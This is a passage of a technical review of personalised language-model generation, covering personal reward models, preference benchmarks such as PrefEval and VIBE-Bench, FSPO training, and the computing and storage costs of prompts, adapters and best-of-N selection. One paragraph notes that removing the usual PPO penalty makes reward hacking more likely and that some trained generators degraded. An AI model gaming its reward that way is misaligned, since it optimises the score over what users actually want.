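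The model is first trained to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 and filtered by rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for ranking each pair of answers correctly and, with half the weight, for covering preferences that the user had stated or that another model had inferred. In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually increases and the model is rewarded only for correct rankings.

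Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on the filtered sets from SynthesizeMe. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard errors of about 1.4 to 2.1 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 to 0.9 on PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B judge, past choices in prompt | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge, SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge, P-GenRM's prompt | 62.2 | 58.3 |
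| o3 judge, P-GenRM's prompt | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Global reward model, 8B | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Global reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts, 8B | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM, 8B | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 8B, combining 24 evaluations | 75.9 | 68.1 |

The o3 row matters most for comparing prompting with training. With a prompt that asks for a persona and criteria, o3 did about as well as the 8B global reward model on both datasets, without any training on them. Unlike Llama-3.3-70B, o3 was not used to filter the pairs. The prompt made a large difference on PRISM, where o3 scored only 56.3% without it. However, the published version of this prompt has fields for the participant's statement of what they want and their ratings of qualities such as factuality. PRISM records both. If the test used them, o3 had more information than the judges with other prompts.

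P-GenRM scored higher still, though it is probably much smaller than o3, so training on the right task helps. Of the 24 evaluations in the last row, 16 are based on the user's own choices and eight on those of similar users. Eight evaluations based only on similar users scored 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, about six and eight points below a single evaluation based on the user's own choices. The same scorer therefore did worse with other people's histories, which is better evidence of personalisation than a comparison with a global model. But when Ma, Zhang and Zhao swapped users' information among draft selectors, the scores hardly changed.

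On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM scored lower with one or two of a user's past choices than the global reward model did with none. The global model scored 67.2%, while versions of P-GenRM that used one, two, three and four choices scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5%. This is hard to explain, because a model that ignored a single uninformative choice should do about as well as the global model. Zhang and colleagues argue that it takes at least three choices to show a consistent pattern, but this doesn't explain why one would be worse than none.

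### Pairs built from what the user asked for

In PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a preferred answer may simply be better for everyone. Ma and colleagues designed Personalized RewardBench to separate personal fit from general quality. It contains 2,830 questions that people posted online about arts, lifestyle and society. Each asker had added a longer account of what they needed. *LaMP-QA* extracted a list of about five points, called a rubric, from each account. Gemini-3-Flash then wrote one answer to cover these points and another to avoid them.

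Five annotators rated all the answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for covering the rubric, while the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. The two were closer in general quality, with the preferred answers averaging 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. A simple classifier given only function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time, so the two kinds of answer also differ slightly in style.

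The most accurate of 17 general models was Gemini-3-Flash, with 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Gemini also generated the answers, which may have given it an advantage. With the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are easy to judge given a description of what the asker wanted.

The 76% figure shows how much a model can infer from the question alone, because these models received no history or other information about the asker. Our researcher might ask how to deal with a supervisor who rejects her titles. Most people in her position would want advice about talking to the supervisor, so a general model could pick the answer that covers this without knowing anything about her.

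Adding raw past posts made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a language model, which they call a planner, to turn the posts into a list of points the asker probably wants covered. With this list, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than without any history. Results were mixed for the reward models that Ma and colleagues trained themselves. Adding user information helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8B base, but with a 3B base it lowered the scores of the two best methods by 1 to 3 points.

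### Does accuracy predict what happens next?

Ma and colleagues claim that accuracy on their benchmark predicts results in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with the weak link between accuracy and results that Rezk and colleagues found for token-by-token guidance. The individual results behind Ma and colleagues' claim show how uncertain it is. The unguided generator's average score for covering the rubric, multiplied by 100, was 13.63.

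| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 22.61 | 33.32 |
| Skywork-8B | 68.5 | 18.71 | 14.19 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9 | 19.04 | 16.53 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8 | 18.95 | 9.33 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 17.93 | 7.68 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 21.93 | 32.87 |

The most accurate of the six models also produced the best text, but the least accurate came a close second in both tests. Without the least accurate model, the rank correlation would rise from 0.26 to 0.70 for best-of-16 selection and from 0.37 to 0.90 for PPO. Because the result depends so much on one model, it can't support a firm claim in either direction.

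The ranking by PPO score may also partly reflect which training runs happened to fail. Ma and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for moving far from the original generator, which makes reward hacking more likely. Two of the six trained generators ended up worse than the untrained one. The generator trained with Skywork-8B scored 36 on lifestyle questions and 2 on society questions.

Both findings could be correct. Best-of-16 selection and PPO apply the reward to complete answers, and researchers also measure reward accuracy on complete answers. ARGS relies on scores for unfinished text, and reward accuracy doesn't measure how good those scores are.

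The pairs also differ. In Personalized RewardBench, both answers address the same question but cover different points, and the generator's drafts vary in the same way. In Pref-LaMP, a reward model can be accurate just by matching titles to topics, which the generator already does well. Ma and colleagues used the same rubrics to build the pairs and to judge the generated answers, whereas Rezk and colleagues compared the wording of each generated title with that of the researcher's own title. A strong link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the generated text is more likely when the training signal, the accuracy test and the final judgement all measure the same thing.

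The six reward models in the table are general, but P-GenRM provides some indirect evidence about personalised ones. Zhang and colleagues used it to train an 8B generator in two ways. Three LLM judges rated the personalised quality of the two trained generators at 3.32 and 3.35 out of 5, against 2.95 for the untrained 8B generator and 3.16 for an untrained 70B one. Zhang and colleagues did not also train a generator with the global reward model, so the improvement could come from answers that are better in general rather than better suited to each user. A more direct test would use several personalised reward models of different accuracy, each both to choose among complete drafts and to guide single answers, for the same users.

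## Preferences expressed in conversation: PrefEval, VIBE-Bench and FSPO

Users mention many of their preferences in passing. Our researcher might say that she can't stand puns in titles, spend an hour asking about statistics and travel, and then ask for a title for her bee abstract. She has stated her preference, so the assistant doesn't need to infer it from old papers or labelled choices, but it still has to find the remark and recognise that it applies.

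### PrefEval: a remark and a later question

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, which was also the main benchmark for REAR. In one example, a user who has mentioned disliking jazz later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where jazz attractions are popular. All the questions follow this pattern, so an answer that ignores the user's preference will tend to conflict with it. A model therefore can't do well just by giving good general advice, as a global reward model could on PRISM and Chatbot Arena.

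The preference can be explicit, like the remark about jazz, or implicit. If our researcher rejected two punning titles and accepted a plain one, the model would have to infer that she dislikes puns. Unrelated turns of conversation separate the preference from the question. In one task, the model writes an answer and an LLM judge checks whether it respects the preference. In the other, the model chooses among ready-made answers.

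The original tests in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* covered ten models and conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. With zero-shot prompting, which here means that the conversation includes the preference but no instruction to use it, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after only ten unrelated turns (about 3,000 tokens). That is a short conversation for these models, so they probably still had access to the preference but failed to connect it with the question.

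The code from Amazon Science compares zero-shot prompting with four other methods: a reminder (one extra sentence before the question), chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason before it answers), retrieval of earlier turns, and self-critique. The reminder in *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), a later test of the same ability, tells the model to "recall my preference indicated in the conversation history". Performance on PrefEval still declined as conversations grew longer, even with better prompts and retrieval. Fine-tuning on PrefEval's own examples improved the results significantly, although a model trained this way may just learn that there is always a preference to look for.

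### PrefEval in 2026

These scores are for models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about current assistants. Newer PrefEval results exist, but mostly for small open models. The table gives accuracy in percent with 50 unrelated turns, from *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026). All four rows use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Explicit preferences | Implicit preferences |
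|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Retrieved parts of the conversation | 47.4 | 32.4 |
| Notes kept by a fixed procedure (LightMem) | 64.2 | 54.8 |
| Notes kept by a trained model (HiPS) | 89.2 | 69.4 |

Retrieval helped, but keeping notes helped much more. One likely reason is that a question about New Orleans doesn't closely resemble a remark about jazz, so a search may return earlier turns about travel instead. Notes avoid this problem if they are short enough to include in every prompt.

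Han and colleagues' method, HiPS, reads the conversation in pieces of about 4,000 tokens, rewrites its notes after each piece, and answers from the final notes. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the notes lead to a correct answer. The training data were 423 examples from a benchmark other than PrefEval. HiPS trains the model in a general skill once and keeps everything about the individual user as text.

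The 32.4% for the whole conversation after 50 turns may come from the multiple-choice task, where guessing earns some points. In the REAR experiments, the same Qwen2.5-7B scored only 13.3 on the writing task after five extra turns, so the higher figure doesn't show that models have improved since the original tests.

For larger models, the nearest evidence comes from *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in which models predict which replies a person preferred in a conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of eleven models, ranking 64.6% of pairs correctly, against about 50% for guessing. The rankings from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.135 and −0.015). Predicting a preferred reply is harder than following a stated preference, so these models could still do well on PrefEval. But the results suggest that a much larger model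 can't necessarily infer what an individual wants.

Remembering a remark is also not enough, because preferences change. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulates six months of conversations for each of 360 users, and 59% of its 4,245 questions involve a preference that changed during that time. If our researcher had since started writing a humorous column, a system that retrieved her old remark about puns would give her worse responses.

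PrefEval tests whether a model follows a user's preference, but not whether it sets the preference aside when a question has nothing to do with it. A model that applied every preference to every question could therefore score well on PrefEval and still be a poor assistant. *PairPref* (2026) aims to test for this by keeping the stored memories fixed and varying the situation.

### When personal context causes factual errors

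Using personal context where it is irrelevant can cause problems, including the factual errors that Sun and colleagues found in personalised models. Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 500 questions that require the user's history and 500 factual questions that don't, split equally between training and testing.

The factual questions come from two existing collections of multi-step questions. For each user, Sun and colleagues chose questions that resembled the user's past conversations but could not be answered from them. If our researcher had often discussed bees, she might get a factual question about a famous beekeeper. PFQABench is therefore a stress test, and its error rates are likely to be higher than in ordinary use.

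They tested four ways of putting history in the prompt, one based on retrieval and three on summaries or profiles, with three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. With retrieval, accuracy fell as the prompt included more of the history.

The instructions in the prompts may explain some of these errors. The retrieval prompt included the instruction to "answer the question based on the relevant chat history", even when the history did not contain the answer. A model following it might reply that it couldn't find the answer, which would count as wrong. Instructions also affect the simulation described earlier, in which small models learned less from a teacher with access to a user's history. The teacher without history was instructed to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the one with history was instructed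 to answer concisely from the chat history. The drop of 10.5% therefore reflects different teaching instructions as well as personal context.

### Removing the history when it does harm

The proposed remedy, FPPS, changes the model's hidden states while it answers. It has three parts:

1. Developers find the layer of the model where adding the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
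2. They train a small classifier on the hidden states at that layer. It learns to tell cases where the history caused a factual error from cases where the history was needed, and outputs a probability of harm, p.
3. The system then adjusts the hidden state according to p.

The hard version removes the effect of the history whenever p exceeds a threshold. If h is the hidden state with the history and h₀ is the hidden state without it, the system replaces h with h − (h − h₀), which is just h₀. The soft version instead adds

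γ × (p − 0.5) × s

where γ sets the strength and s is the average hidden state for correctly answered factual questions minus the average for correctly answered personal ones. A p above 0.5 pushes the model towards factual answering, and a p below 0.5 pushes it towards using the history. The mixed version uses the soft adjustment below the threshold and the hard one above it. These are the accuracies (%) with retrieved history:

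| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, personal | Llama-3.1-8B, factual | Qwen2.5-14B, personal | Qwen2.5-14B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35.6 | 8.8 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Soft | 36.0 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| Hard | 25.6 | 80.8 | 34.0 | 80.8 |
| Mixed | 34.8 | 80.4 | 36.0 | 80.0 |

The mixed version restored factual accuracy to about 80% and lowered scores on personal questions by at most three points. Most of the gain came from removing the history, since the soft adjustment did much less on its own. Sun and colleagues do not report the models' factual accuracy without any history, but the hard version gives a rough estimate. If that accuracy is near 80%, personal context and its instructions caused most of the errors.

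A simpler remedy might work equally well. The classifier's examples of harm were all encyclopaedic questions, and its examples of benefit were all questions about the user, so it may have learned mainly to tell the two kinds of question apart. An ordinary classifier, or the language model itself, could probably do that from the wording and leave the history out of the prompt for encyclopaedic questions. This would also work with commercial models whose hidden states outside developers can't access, but Sun and colleagues did not test it. Questions that need both a fact and the user's history would be harder, such as which journal on bees would suit our researcher's next paper.

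### VIBE-Bench: profiles that don't state the preference

A history can also be relevant without mentioning the preference. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built *VIBE-BENCH*, a benchmark of such cases, from 12,239 synthetic conversations between a chatbot and 3,504 invented people, who talk about their work and hobbies. Each person's history has two to four conversations, none of which states the preference that the test question depends on.

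In one task, the person describes a distressing event and the model writes a supportive reply. The right approach depends on the person's personality, which the model has to infer from the earlier conversations. Jiang and colleagues decided which strategy suits each person using psychological research that links the Big Five personality traits (such as extraversion and conscientiousness) with different ways of managing emotions. In the other task, the model decides whether a person's job matches the interests that their hobbies suggest.

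For each method, the table shows averages over six models on 128 human-checked test cases. The ROUGE-L column compares the supportive reply with the benchmark's reference reply.

| Method | Right support strategy (%) | Support reply, ROUGE-L | Job match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 21.5 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| Full history in prompt | 18.4 | 17.0 | 60.8 |
| Profile summary | 24.2 | 17.6 | 62.2 |
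| Retrieval by words (BM25) | 21.5 | 17.5 | 55.5 |
| Retrieval by meaning | 22.7 | 17.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0 | 26.7 | 84.0 |

Among the prompted methods, a summary worked best on both tasks. Summaries often mentioned the person's occupation, which the job task depends on, while a search for text similar to the question could easily miss it. Including the full history did slightly worse than including none on the support task, but with 128 cases the standard error for a single model is almost four points, so the differences on that task are uncertain.

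Fine-tuned models did far better than prompted ones on the job task. Jiang and colleagues trained them on conversations from people other than the test person, and the test occupations did not appear in training. The fine-tuned models were also generally smaller, with 3 to 14 billion parameters compared with 8 to 235 billion for the prompted ones. Training therefore taught them something about jobs and interests that the larger models did not apply from a prompt alone.

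On the support task, the fine-tuned models produced replies much closer to the reference wording but chose the right strategy least often. They had learned the style of the dataset's supportive replies but not which reply suits which person. If ROUGE had been the only metric, this would have looked like a clear success for personalisation.

To find out where the fine-tuned models failed, Jiang and colleagues changed what the history contained. When the person stated the preferred strategy, two fine-tuned models scored 100%. When the models only had to link a personality trait to a strategy, they scored 57% and 68%. In the full task, they scored about 18%. Training on worked reasoning that named the trait and the link before giving the answer raised strategy accuracy by 44 points. The models could thus use the links between traits and strategies when the training data stated them, but did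 not learn them from examples of replies.

However, the benchmark's right answers come from GPT-5-mini, not from people's actual preferences. For each event, the model chose one strategy from those that suited the trait, so a reply using another suitable strategy may count as wrong. The links also describe averages over many people, so an introverted person may want the kind of support that extraverts usually prefer. Jiang and colleagues warn that such inferences should never override what a user says. If our researcher told the assistant how she likes to handle a rejected paper, it would not need to guess from her hobbies.

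### Reversing the history

VIBE-Bench gives each person one history and one right answer. Changing the history while keeping the request the same tests more directly whether a model uses the history. For example, one version of our researcher could always pick titles phrased as questions over technical ones, and another version could do the opposite. A model that writes the same title for both has ignored their choices, however good the title is.

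*In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (2025) runs this kind of test on synthetic data, for both judging and writing answers. Off-the-shelf models struggled at both tasks. Fine-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters did better, and the paper describes fine-tuning as "almost necessary" for models to use the feedback in their prompts.

The last step in that paper combines a reward model with in-context examples. A personalised reward model takes the user's feedback as input and helps select training answers for the generator by rejection sampling, which means producing several answers and keeping only those that score well enough. After training, the generator adapts to a new user from the feedback in its prompt, so the reward model doesn't have to guide each answer.

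These results suggest that the strong performance of in-context examples in Pref-LaMP may not generalise, because the counterfactual test includes no samples of the user's writing for the model to imitate.

### FSPO: training a model to read choices

*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator directly for this inference. Each training example contains several of one user's labelled choices, followed by a new request with two possible answers. With the earlier choices in its prompt, the model learns to assign a higher probability to the answer this user would prefer.

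The training compares the model with a reference copy, saved after an initial stage in which it learned to imitate preferred answers. For each pair, it computes

gap = log [P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)] − log [P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected)]

where P is the probability from the model in training and P_ref is the probability from the reference copy. The loss, taken from an existing method called IPO, is

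(gap − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred title by 1.5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 0.5. The gap is then 2 and the loss is (2 − 5)² = 9. The loss falls to zero at a gap of 5 and rises beyond it, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, which can push a model to extremes when the labels are very consistent.

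Users in the training data may prefer opposite answers to the same request, so the model can't minimise the loss with one fixed ranking and has to use the choices in the prompt. GPO learns from many users' choices in a similar way, but it only predicts labels, while FSPO trains a model that writes answers.

FSPO therefore lies between prompting and reward modelling. Developers train one set of weights on preference pairs, as they would for a reward model, and use the change in the model's own log-probabilities as the reward. But they don't fit anything to a new user. Our researcher would make a few choices, which the system would put in the prompt as text, and she could correct or delete them later.

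In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user, then answers with both the description and the choices in its prompt. The description resembles the personas in SynthesizeMe, except that Singh and colleagues train the model to write descriptions closer to the true one. In their example, the generated description is still rather general. It mentions personal growth, nature and human connection, while the true user is a 53-year-old travel blogger interested in living in a van.

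### Where the synthetic users come from

No large public dataset has enough ordinary requests with consistent choices from many real people, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences. They built three tasks. In Reviews, the model writes a film or book review that is either positive or negative, and either short or long. In ELIX, it writes explanations suited to a reader's education. Roleplay, the most general, covers everyday questions from 1,500 invented people who differ in age, gender and location.

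The answers had to differ enough for users to prefer one over another. Asking a model the same question repeatedly gave nearly identical answers, with an average similarity of 0.94 (identical texts score 1). Singh and colleagues therefore had the model list different viewpoints first and write an answer for each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might be watching videos, using a recipe book or taking a class. With several models writing the answers, the average similarity fell to 0.71.

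Each invented person's preferences also had to be consistent. If a short description did not mention food, a labelling model could prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When a description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the description to justify it. Later labels followed the expanded description. The average entropy of the labels fell from 0.64 to 0.13, where 0.69 is the entropy of a coin toss. The random picks also produce some combinations of tastes that a language model might not invent by itself.

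This consistency helps training, but it also makes the invented people easier to predict than real ones. A real user may want a quiet weekend one week and a party the next.

### How much comes from reading the choices?

The base model was Llama-3.2-3B. For Roleplay, GPT-4o compared each method's answers with the base model's, using each invented user's full description.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate (%) |
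|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 50.0 |
| Base model, prompted | Eight choices | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate preferred answers | Eight choices | 62.8 |
| VPL | Past choices | 67.3 |
| IPO on everyone's preferences | None | 72.4 |
| FSPO | Eight choices | 82.6 |
| FSPO, writing a description first | Eight choices | 90.3 |
| Base model, prompted | True description | 90.9 |

FSPO did far better than prompting the model with the same choices. However, IPO achieved more than two-thirds of FSPO's lead over the base model without any information about the individual. This ordinary preference training taught the model what these users and their GPT-4o judge liked in general. Giving the model the user's eight choices added another ten points, and having it write a description of the user added almost eight more.

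With fewer choices, FSPO did worse than general training with IPO. FSPO scored 65.7% with one choice, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, while IPO scored 72.4% with none.

The bottom row of the table matters most for choosing between prompting and training. The untrained 3B model did as well as the best version of FSPO when its prompt contained the user's true description, even though it could not work out a description from the user's choices. Our researcher may therefore get most of the benefit without any training by writing a few sentences about what she wants. But real people can't list all their tastes, and the descriptions here were unusually complete because they also determined the labels.

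Prompting also did well when the preference was simple. On the easier ELIX task, which has only five education levels, prompting with eight or fewer choices gave a win rate of 92.4%, compared with 97.8% for FSPO. On the harder version, with 550 users whose expertise varied by subject, the win rate was 81.4% for prompting and 91.8% for FSPO.

### The human study

Singh and colleagues then tested the Roleplay model with 50 people recruited online, evenly divided by gender and continent. Each person first chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and FSPO used these choices as its examples. They then compared FSPO's answer with another model's on 11 new questions, in random order. Participants preferred FSPO's answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the base model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the dataset.

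Singh and colleagues kept the answers at about 250 words, removed special formatting and matched the number of viewpoints, so participants could not prefer an answer just because it was longer or tidier. With at most 550 comparisons from 50 people, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the reported margins of error of one to two points are probably too narrow because each person made several comparisons.

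The study shows that training on invented users can produce answers that real people prefer, but not that people preferred them because the answers fitted their own tastes. Neither competing model had the participant's nine choices in its prompt, and neither had been trained with IPO, the general preference method that had a 72.4% win rate with synthetic users. That is higher than FSPO's 68.2% with real people, so general improvements could account for much of the human result. PReF's study with 28 volunteers didn't settle this question either.

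FSPO also scored 82.8% at predicting held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for IPO and the roughly 64% that other groups obtained with global reward models. One possible explanation for the high score is overlap between the examples in the prompt and the test pairs, since one rated answer can appear in more than one PRISM pair. If an example shows that the user liked an answer, and the same answer appears in the test pair, the model can choose correctly without learning anything about the user's taste. Singh and colleagues do not say whether they prevented this overlap.

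All of these comparisons used a generator with three billion parameters. In Pref-LaMP, in-context examples helped much more at seven billion parameters than at three billion, and a larger model might also be better at inferring a user's taste from eight choices. FSPO's lead over prompting could therefore shrink with a larger generator. But larger models might also learn more from FSPO's training, and Singh and colleagues leave the question open.

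## What each approach costs in data, computing and upkeep

A more accurate method may still be a poor choice if it needs data that the user doesn't have, slows down answers or stops working when the generator changes. The table compares the data, computing and upkeep each approach needs.

| Method | What the user supplies | Training | Extra work per answer | When the generator changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
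| Written summary | A description, or a history to summarise | None | A slightly longer prompt | Keep the text |
| Retrieved examples | Past texts or choices | None | A search and a much longer prompt | Keep the text |
| Personal reward vector (PReF, LoRe) | Roughly 4 to 100 choices | A shared model, then a quick fit for each user | Reward scores for tokens or drafts | Keep the reward model, retune its weight |
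| Shared ranker | A profile for the prompt | One small network for everyone | Up to 64 drafts | Retrain the ranker |
| Per-user adapter | A long history | Separate training for each user | Very little | Retrain every adapter |

Past texts usually take the user no extra effort to produce. Our researcher, for example, has already written her thirty papers. Choosing between answers takes more effort the longer the answers are. She could choose between nine pairs of titles in a minute or two. In FSPO's human study, each of the nine opening choices was between two answers of about 250 words, for a total of about 4,500 words, or about 18 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute.

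### The arithmetic for one user

The calculations below use illustrative numbers, not measurements. Suppose our researcher wants a 20-token title one day and a 500-token answer on another, and that each example in her prompt takes up 250 tokens.

| Method | 20-token title | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples in the prompt | 2,000 more prompt tokens | 2,000 more prompt tokens |
| Token-by-token guidance, ten candidates | 200 reward scores | 5,000 reward scores |
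| Best of 64 | 1,280 tokens written | 32,000 tokens written |

The examples add the same number of tokens however long the answer is, while the other two methods need more computation for longer answers. The generator can also process all the prompt tokens at once but has to produce the answer one token at a time, so processing 2,000 prompt tokens delays the answer much less than producing 2,000 tokens would.

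Caching may avoid some of this computation. A server can keep its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with exactly the same text. This works well for a fixed summary or set of examples. Retrieved examples change from one request to the next, so the server can reuse only the results for the instructions that come before them.

The computing needed for 5,000 reward scores depends on whether the reward model keeps its intermediate results. If it does, it processes one new token per score; otherwise it reprocesses the answer each time, which averages about 250 tokens per score, or 1.25 million in total. A reward model like GenARM's would need 500 passes for the long answer, one for each token.

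### Measured time

Published timings were measured on different hardware and with different generators, so they are mainly useful for comparing methods within a study. Chen and colleagues timed PAD with an eight-billion-parameter generator. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, timed prompts and adapters with Qwen2.5-7B on tasks from *LaMP* and LongLaMP. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate*, also timed prompts and adapters, using Llama-2-7B on film tags and scholarly titles.

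| Study | Method | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | PAD, taking the top token | 2.1 × unguided generator |
| Chen and colleagues | PAD, sampling tokens | 3.0 × unguided generator |
| Chen and colleagues | Best of 10 | 10.4 × unguided generator |
| Tan and colleagues | Two retrieved items | 1.4 × no user information |
| Tan and colleagues | Summary and retrieved items | 2.1 × no user information |
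| Tan and colleagues | Whole history in the prompt | 14.4 × no user information |
| Tan and colleagues | Per-user adapter | 1.1 × no user information |
| Yang and colleagues | Four retrieved items | 1.9 to 2.3 × per-user adapter |

Retrieval adds a little computation, mostly because it lengthens the prompt. Yang and colleagues point out that searching one person's history takes little time because the history is small. Including all of it in the prompt is far slower, which is a good reason to use retrieval even when the whole history would fit.

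PAD scores ten candidates at each step but only doubles or triples the generation time, because it computes all ten rewards together. It also needs about 17 GB of extra memory, which is roughly the size of a second eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter and doubles what the generator needs alone. A service with many users would need only one copy of this second model, because all users can share it.

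### The cost of 64 drafts

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* has the most detailed timings for choosing among drafts. On one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 64 short drafts in 0.65 seconds and 64 long answers in about 11 seconds. The short drafts averaged only 10 milliseconds each because the card worked on many at once. Batching shortens the wait, but on a busy server the 63 unused drafts still take up capacity that could have gone to other people's requests.

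The small ranker scored all 64 drafts in 0.098 milliseconds, while reward models of about eight billion parameters took 2.4 seconds on average. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* calls this a gap of four orders of magnitude. The ranker's figure applies only if the system saves the generator's hidden states during writing, but the current code recomputes them in a separate pass that takes 0.13 seconds. With that pass included, choosing a short text takes about 0.8 seconds in total, compared with 3.0 seconds with a large reward model. Part of the difference arises because the reward models ran on slower serving software.

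Faster scoring can't help much with long answers, because even if it were instant, the user would still wait 11 seconds for the drafts and see nothing until the system had chosen one. The same ranker can steer a single answer with much less computation, because it acts only when the generator's prediction is uncertain. At the default setting, it acted on 4% to 39% of tokens, but steering gave little of the benefit of choosing among drafts.

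### Training and storing adapters

Adapters add little time per answer because they are made in advance. Tan and colleagues took 20.44 seconds to train an adapter for each user, while their hypernetwork generated one in 0.57 seconds. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds (about seven and a half hours), and they calculate that it saves time overall after 1,450 users.

The saving depends on how often the system has to produce a new adapter. Their standard profile combines a summary of the user with items retrieved for the current request, so the system needs a new adapter each time the request changes. An adapter made from the summary alone could be reused, but in their test on unusual users it lowered average classification accuracy from 58.1% to 56.2%.

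Storage also differs widely between methods. Yang and colleagues trained adapters of rank 16 on two weight matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B. The model has 32 layers and each of these matrices is 4,096 × 4,096, so one adapter contains about 8.4 million numbers. The table gives estimated storage for our researcher and for a million users like her. The estimates use two bytes per number for adapters, four bytes per number for vectors and four characters per token for text.

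| Stored information | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-number reward vector | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| Thirty abstracts with titles | 30 KB | 30 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 17 MB | 17 TB |

A large company can afford to store seventeen terabytes, but the server also has to load the right adapter into memory before it answers each person. The vector's small size is somewhat misleading because the vector is useless without the shared reward model.

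### Dividing a history between training and retrieval

Yang and colleagues try to avoid the long prompt when an adapter is good enough. They measure how closely a user's past items cluster around one subject, then train an adapter on the 30% to 80% of items nearest the centre, using a larger share when the history is more concentrated. The remaining items stay available for retrieval. If our researcher asks for a title for another bee paper, the system uses only the adapter, but for her first paper on soil chemistry it would also retrieve examples.

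For three example users, the combined system took 1.5 to 2.2 seconds per title, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 for retrieval and 1.3 for an adapter alone. Its ROUGE-1 scores were 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than those for retrieval. These gains may be somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues set the training shares using results on the same two tasks, though the same shares also worked best on four other *LaMP* tasks.

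The study also suggests that the range of subjects in a user's history matters more than the history's length. For titles, retrieval beat adapters by 2.0 points among users with the most scattered histories and lost by 0.3 among those with the most concentrated. Among users with similarly concentrated histories, the ranking of the basic methods changed little with the amount of data. This complicates Salemi and Zamani's earlier suggestion that adapters mainly need longer histories.

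The timings leave out adapter training, which happens before the user asks anything. That is reasonable for measuring how long a user waits, but a service still has to pay for the training and maintain an adapter and a search index for every user.

### When preferences or generators change

If our researcher starts to like puns, she can edit a written summary in seconds. Retrieved examples update as she writes new papers, although the search may keep returning old ones. A reward vector needs new choices from her and a rule that gives old ones less weight, or her earlier dislike will keep affecting it. An adapter needs retraining, ideally without the examples that no longer reflect her taste.

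Replacing the generator is a bigger problem for some methods than for others. A text profile works with any language model, though developers may need to adjust the prompt. Developers can also reuse a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues used the PAD reward model with four other generators without retraining it, and it improved the average win rate with each.

The ranker uses one generator's hidden states, so changing the generator requires new training drafts and a new ranker, but no work from users. At the measured speeds, generating 64 drafts for each of 10,000 training requests would take about 1.8 hours for short texts and 31 hours for long ones.

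Adapters are the hardest to maintain because each fits only the weights of the generator it was trained with. At 20.44 seconds each, retraining a million adapters one after another would take 237 days on the same hardware. A new hypernetwork could produce them in about a week, including its own training. A company could spread either job over many machines, but it would have to repeat all the work for every new generator.

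### Which methods work with closed models

Prompting works through any interface that accepts text, including an ordinary chat window. Best-of-N selection also works with any service that returns several answers, as long as the scorer reads text. The other methods need more access:

- Reward-guided decoding needs the probabilities of the likely next tokens and a way to choose one and continue.
- The small ranker needs the generator's hidden states.
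- Per-user adapters need access to the weights, or a provider that trains and runs adapters for its customers.

To guide an answer, an outside program has to intervene before the model generates the next token, so an interface that only returns a few token probabilities with the finished answer isn't enough. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2026) report that the interfaces for GPT and Gemini models can't resume from a partly written answer. Sending the partial text back as a new message led to inconsistent answers, so they used open models in their experiments instead.

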